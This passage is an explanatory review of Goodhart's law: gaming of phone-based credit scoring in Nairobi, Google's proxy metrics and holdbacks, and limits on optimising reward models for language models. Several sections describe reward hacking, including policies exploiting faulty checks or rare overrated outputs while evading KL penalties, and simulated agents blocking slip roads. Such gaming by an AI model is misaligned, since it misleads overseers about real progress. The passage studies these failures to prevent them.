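Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this idea with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans based on how people use their phones, and borrowers try to work out what the lenders look for. One fraudster studied a lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

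Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. Instead, their app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to the traits it predicted, such as income. The researchers treated participants' earlier survey answers about themselves as the truth.

In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received. This showed how much each behaviour changed for a given reward. Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for being classed as a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used an ordinary statistical rule or one that accounted for gaming, and whether it told participants how the rule worked.

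The model assumes that a person who gets β cents for each action changes the number of actions by β/c, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The value of c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. High earners sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each one. The model predicts that an average participant would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The adjusted rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which the model predicts would lead to about three fewer texts a week. The payment for each call changed much less, from 0.625 cents under the ordinary rule to 0.542 cents under the adjusted one.

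Gaming would do little harm to the predictions if everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, because the rule could subtract that amount. But a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as one at the 10th. Frankel and Kartik's model also has people differ in gaming ability.

The table gives the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

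| Rule | Participants knew only what the app was guessing | Participants also knew the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Switching to the adjusted rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3 per cent. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

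This randomised experiment with real money is good evidence that the adjustment helps, but much weaker evidence that such a rule would be good enough for lending. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so even a rule that nobody gamed would have done little better than paying everyone the same. Some of the other characteristics were also about phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent before the rewards began.

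The researchers' model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64. Its forecast of $4.02 for the adjusted rule was much closer. People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, sending more texts and making fewer calls, although these changes were too variable to rule out chance. So secrecy gave some protection for a few weeks, but the fraud with the SIM cards suggests that a determined borrower can get round it.

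This method can lead to the opposite decision from a causal one. Suppose practice is easy to increase and also causes learning. A school that wants pupils to learn should reward practice, but a rule built only to predict would give it less weight because pupils can easily change it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, states that its model leaves out behaviour that causes the outcome. Anyone using the model must therefore first decide whether a change in behaviour would be gaming or improvement, the same problem that Miller and colleagues describe.

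### Google's holdbacks

An organisation that can't predict how a proxy will fail can keep checking it against the goal while using it. Technology companies do this because they want to know whether a product change will bring people back in the long run, but usually have only a week or two of data when they decide whether to launch it.

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2023) describes Google's approach. The goal was the number of people using a recommendation system each day, which moves too little in most short experiments to be useful. The researchers looked at 70 other metrics across more than 300 past experiments. Metrics that reacted more often to product changes tended to be less closely correlated with the goal, so the researchers searched for weighted averages of metrics that gave the best trade-off between responsiveness and correlation.

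They then tested the chosen proxy on more than 500 experiments over the next six months. It detected effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term user count did. When the longer-term count changed significantly, the proxy had detected the change 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the short-term count. The proxy showed the wrong direction of effect in none of these experiments and in under 1 per cent of cases in other analyses. But "longer-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the test provides little evidence about effects that take a year to appear.

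For longer-term checks, Zito and colleagues recommend a *holdback*, in which the company keeps a random group of users on the old version while everyone else gets all the changes it has launched based on the proxy. Suppose it launches 20 changes and the proxy predicts that each will raise daily use by 0.1 per cent, or 2 per cent in total. If the margin of error is 0.3 percentage points, the company can't measure the effect of any one change, but it can measure their combined effect. If daily use differs by only 0.5 per cent between the two groups, the proxy has overstated the benefit fourfold.

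A holdback tests the proxy on the changes that the proxy led the company to choose, so it directly measures whether the proxy stays valid when optimised. A correlation across all past experiments is a less direct test because it includes many changes that the company would never have launched. Zito and colleagues call the holdback the best tool they have found for validating proxies. They also recalculate the weights every five or six months, in case the kinds of changes that teams propose have shifted.

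### Retraining a reward model on current answers

As training moves a language model away from the answers that people compared, developers can periodically pause, ask people to compare the model's current answers, and train a new reward model on their choices. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests how well this works over four rounds.

A large "gold" reward model took the place of people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those choices, then optimised the language model to score highly on the smaller model.

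In the first round, the gold score eventually collapsed below zero as the language model moved further from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, provided the researchers restarted the language model from its original version each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The researchers compared several ways of using the earlier rounds:

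| What they varied | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | All comparisons from every round | The latest comparisons alone, or an equally large sample from all rounds, helped less |
| Reward models used for scoring | No clear winner among the smallest models | Combining old and new models came close to pooling the data when the models were larger |
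| Starting point for the language model | The original version, every time | A model that continued from its last version did not recover |

Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons still worked much better than stopping after one round, which also used 1,000 comparisons. The benefit must therefore have come from judging newer answers as well as from having more data.

Repairing the measure did not undo what the language model had already learned. When training continued from the model's last version, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward models were better by then. Starting again avoids this but loses any useful progress. Starting partway between the old and new versions led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

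The language model had only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment also shares the main limitation of Gao and colleagues' work, which is that it treats the judge's verdicts as correct by definition.

### Restoration against replacement

Few studies test both restoring the link and replacing the measure in the same setting. The Nairobi experiment compared an ordinary rule with an adjusted one, but it did not test replacement, which would have required a group whose rule dropped the easily manipulated behaviours and used others instead.

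In simulations based on their data, Björkegren and colleagues found that giving less weight to the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate worked better than dropping them. Dropping them made rules harder to game, but it also removed useful information and sometimes made predictions worse. In extreme cases, none of the remaining behaviours was predictive enough to use.

They also simulated the common practice of retraining an ordinary rule whenever people's behaviour changes. After roughly four rounds, this worked about as well as adjusting for gaming. Then performance got worse, and for intelligence it fell below its starting level.

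An invented example in the same paper shows how retraining can go in circles. One of three behaviours predicts the outcome very well but is easy to change, and gaming is ten times as easy for half the people as for the rest. The table gives average squared errors. The last row, added for comparison, gives the error from treating everyone as average.

| Rule | Error on the data used to build it | Error once people respond |
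|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.9 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Adjusted for gaming | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Everyone treated as average | 10 | 10 |

The ordinary rule relies on the behaviour that is easy to change, so people change that behaviour. The retrained rule relies on the other two behaviours instead, so people change those and leave the first alone. The first then looks reliable again, and the next rule relies on it. Each new rule fits its own data well but fails as soon as it is used. The adjusted rule avoids this, but it does only moderately better than treating everyone as average, so most of its advantage comes from giving the data very little weight.

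Keeping old data can break the cycle because it preserves a record of past tricks, even when nobody is currently using them. In a similar simulation, Björkegren and colleagues retrained the rule on everything they had seen so far. Its error fell from 3,961 to 8.4 after two rounds, but took about 1,000 rounds to get almost as low as the adjusted rule's 1.9. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling all the data worked best.

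These simulations probably overstate how well the adjusted rule works, because the simulated people respond according to the rule's own model. When the researchers doubled the costs it used and ignored links between behaviours, its error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, slightly worse than treating everyone as average. The field experiment is better evidence because real people could respond in ways that differed from the model.

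Restoring the link and replacing the measure can also work together. In the three-task example, the school got 80 per cent of the attainable surplus either by making the trick four times as hard or by switching to a test whose best trick was worth half as much. Doing both would give it 94 per cent.

Replacing the measure works better when the old one never covered something that matters. Reading nail counts more carefully, for example, would not show how strong the nails are. Restoring the link works better when the old measure still contains useful information and people can observe the goal at least occasionally.

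### Cost, delay and corrupted checks

The Nairobi researchers had to pay people for months to learn how hard each behaviour was to change, and they did so for only 64 of the more than 1,000 behaviours their app recorded. The difficulty can also change, for example if calls become cheaper. To find tricks that people might otherwise discover later, the researchers held focus groups on how to game each behaviour and shared the ideas with participants, but a professional fraudster may still think of others.

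Surveys may be a cheaper substitute for the experiment. In the appendix to a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates the costs from a survey that asked people how others would respond to rewards. In simulations for income, the ordinary disclosed rule had an error of $3.88, compared with $3.64 for a rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment, so the survey achieved about four fifths of the experiment's improvement. For intelligence, the survey brought no improvement and the experiment hardly any.

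Checking against the goal can be expensive too, as it was in the job-training trial. It also takes as long as the goal takes to appear. A company that checks its proxy every six months could launch changes based on a broken proxy for most of that time. A holdback also means withholding changes from some people that may be good for them.

Some goals can never be observed directly. A school can compare its test with another test, but not with knowledge itself. Likewise, retraining a reward model on people's choices makes it match those choices more closely, including any misplaced preference for long answers.

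People may also start to game the check. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian study of a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent to seem less wealthy, which would have misled a researcher who used that survey to check the census. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study of Chilean fish vendors, in which stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped the vendors learn how inspectors worked and get better at evading them.

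A check can lose value even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose a company tries ten proxies and keeps the one that agrees best with its holdback. Some of that agreement will be luck, so the company needs to test the chosen proxy on a new group of users to find out how good it is. An audit measure can become a target in this way even without a formal reward, if people keep using it to choose between options.

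## Does it help to optimise less hard?

A third response is to limit how hard the measure is optimised, without changing the measure or its link to what it measures. In the nail factory model, rewarding quantity raised the value of the output from 1.6 to 2, then lowered it to 1.41. The factory started at a quantity of 0.2, and stopping anywhere below 1.4 would have left the planners better off. A rough limit would therefore have prevented harm, but to find the best stopping point, the planners would have needed to know what quality was worth.

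### Stopping early

Gao and colleagues also found overoptimisation curves that rise and then fall, but they located the peak with a gold score that developers normally don't have. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stopping rule that doesn't require seeing the true reward, only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward improve.

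A policy moves when training changes how often it takes each action in each situation. At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction, but limits on what the system can do then force it to turn. The rule is to stop training once the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction.

Suppose a proxy rewards a walker for going east, and the right direction is somewhere within 30 degrees of east. A step is certain to make progress only if it gains more than sin 30° = 0.5 of a step eastwards, so walking due east helps. If a wall forces the walker to turn 45 degrees towards the north, each step still gains 0.71 eastwards and makes some progress even if the right direction is 30 degrees south of east. If another wall forces a turn to 70 degrees from east, each step gains only 0.34 eastwards and could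 be a step backwards, so the walker stops. But if the right direction was 30 degrees north of east, each further step would have made 0.77 of a step of progress.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with a goal and a cliff. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

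Setting the angle θ too low can do as much damage as having no rule, while setting it too high only sacrifices more reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, where available. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action, which may take a lot of resources and be noisy for a large system.

### Penalties for moving away

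Developers of language models usually limit the pressure with a penalty. Training maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence is between the model in training and a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of log(new probability / old probability). A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

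*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction. The penalty keeps exploits rare only if the reference policy seldom uses them and the divergence stays small. If the reference policy exploits a faulty check once in 1,000 answers, a KL divergence of 0.1 allows the new policy to exploit it in up to 4 per cent of answers, and a divergence of 1 allows up to 22 per cent.

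Heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally producing a vastly overrated output. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that chance to 10/t. Outputs above t have an average reward of 1.5t, so this adds about 15 to the overall average, however large t is.

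| Reward of the overrated outputs | Old chance | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

If the chance of a reward above t fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the same trick would require a divergence of about 10 in both rows. With heavy tails, the penalty almost disappears as the outputs get more extreme, and if the goal is light-tailed, the policy may be no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find such policies, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. The trick also fails if the reward has an upper limit.

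*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes a limit that still works when errors are heavy-tailed. It caps how much more likely any action can become than under the reference policy. With a tenfold cap, an output that the reference policy produces once in a million answers could appear at most once in 100,000.

Developers can also periodically reset the reference policy to the latest version of the model. In theory, k stages with a penalty of β should give the same final policy as a single stage with a penalty of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the proxy reward was similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The strength of the penalty therefore doesn't fully determine the result.

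### A guarantee for correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) asked what kind of limit would guarantee that a policy does no harm. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Outside those situations and actions, the two rewards can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns.

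Their limit applies to a policy's *occupancy measure*, μ, the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each situation, with later times usually counting for less. They compare the new policy with the reference policy using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum of (μ_new − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

If the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

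with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy gains 0.5 on the proxy. If the divergence is 0.25, the smallest that allows this gain, the true reward must rise by at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.25. If the policy gets the same gain from behaviour that used to be rare, and the divergence is 1, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

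The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the right-hand side is above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that sometimes no policy meets this condition, even when one exists that improves both rewards. Maximising the right-hand side is still safe, because leaving the policy unchanged always gives a value of zero.

The chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from about 100,000 in the first row to 100 million in the second, while the KL divergence shrinks.

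Penalising changes in occupancy rather than in actions also matters in long tasks, where small changes in each action add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose went far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

The researchers tried several penalties in five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the system's cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

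| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
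| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the disastrous results in the "no penalty" column. The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the available improvement in traffic and blood glucose, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation, perhaps because good policies there differed too much from the reference policy. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the usual penalty was small compared with the variation between runs.

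The method probably works less well in practice than these results suggest. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which developers can't normally do. The theorem suggests a strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but developers have no principled way to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues also found that the trained policies still did some things the reference policy never did, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them. The network that estimated the divergence had been trained too little, and training it for longer reduced the problem.

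Liu and colleagues also worked out the worst case among all true rewards with a given correlation. In the example above, when the divergence is 0.25, the worst case is a gain of 0.4, compared with 0.25 under the original bound, so that bound can be quite pessimistic. The policies they trained against this worst case did better in that case than the earlier method's policies, and about as well on the true reward.

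### Committing to react less

The colleges in the earlier example did better by committing in advance to give test scores less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why by splitting the colleges' average squared error into two parts. One part arises because gaming hides some of the differences between pupils, and the other arises if the colleges don't make the best use of what the scores still reveal.

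The table shows both parts when the stakes are 1 instead of 2.

| Weight on the score | Error from gaming | Error from poor use of the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (face value) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (best prediction, given how pupils respond) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignore the scores) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second error is smallest at a weight of 0.68, so setting the weight slightly lower barely increases that error but still reduces gaming. The colleges therefore do better with a weight somewhat below 0.68, even though they knowingly waste some information.

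The gain here is modest, about 9 per cent of the error, but it can be much larger if the pupils with the lowest natural scores are the best at gaming. In an extreme case, the ordinary rule does hardly better than ignoring the scores, while the committed rule is almost perfect. To set the weight, the colleges need to know how gaming ability relates to natural scores and, once the stakes are taken into account, how much gaming ability varies compared with those scores.

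The advice to put less weight on scores can reverse if gaming ability is itself valuable. For example, skill at preparing for a test may also help a student at college. If the stakes are 1 and gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what colleges want to know, they should put more weight on scores than the best prediction would. The same can be true if colleges want pupils to put effort into preparing.

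### Keeping the weights uncertain

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employer who wants effort on two measured tasks, when only the worker knows which is easier. They prove that if the worker knows how much each task counts towards pay, no simple pay formula, or choice of formulas, can get workers to do both tasks regardless of which one they find easier. The employer can instead toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task counts more.

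Suppose the harder task is 1.25 times as burdensome, and the coin decides which task pays 10 a point while the other pays nothing. A worker who put 4.4 units of effort into the easy task alone would earn either 44 or nothing on top of fixed pay. In the model, a moderately cautious worker (risk aversion 0.1) puts 2.1 units into the easy task and 1.9 into the hard one, and earns either 21 or 19. A worker who knew the weights were equal and bore the same total burden would put all 4.4 units into the easy task.

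The employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk. The coin toss costs only about 0.06 here, because the worker has mostly insured against it by balancing the tasks. The larger cost comes from basing pay on one measure instead of two, because luck no longer averages out between them. If luck has a variance of 0.2 in each measure, compensating the worker for it costs 1.0 instead of 0.4.

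Known weights are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or doesn't care enough about balance. They are also better if the worker hardly minds risk. If the worker in the example were a twentieth as risk-averse, they would ignore the hard task despite the coin toss. Uncertain weights work best when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they are very risk-averse and luck has little effect on the measures.

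In 2004, Bevan and Hood, who documented the gaming of English hospital targets, recommended more randomness in assessment. Ederer and colleagues note that Bevan and Hood compared this to an exam with unseen questions, for which students have to study the whole syllabus. But uncertainty about how measures will be weighted can protect only work that is measured. For example, choosing randomly between two waiting-time targets won't restore lost follow-up appointments for eye patients if nothing records those appointments.

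### When full pressure is safe

If a measure would stay reliable under harder optimisation, limiting the optimisation has no benefit and gives up progress towards the goal. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the goal has no upper limit, and the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the expected goal without limit. They acknowledge, though, that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. The heavy-tailed trick would have gained little with the reward model they searched, since using the best text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13.

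In Frankel and Kartik's model, colleges can give the scores full weight if everyone games them to the same extent. Karwowski and colleagues' rule never stops optimisation early if the proxy and the true reward rank all policies the same way.

Data collected before the pressure began cannot confirm any of these conditions. Karwowski and colleagues suggest treating the limit set by their rule as a point at which to gather more information, rather than as a permanent limit. When the next step could do harm under some possible true reward, the developer would pay for expert judgements to narrow down the possible rewards, then continue if the step then looked safe.
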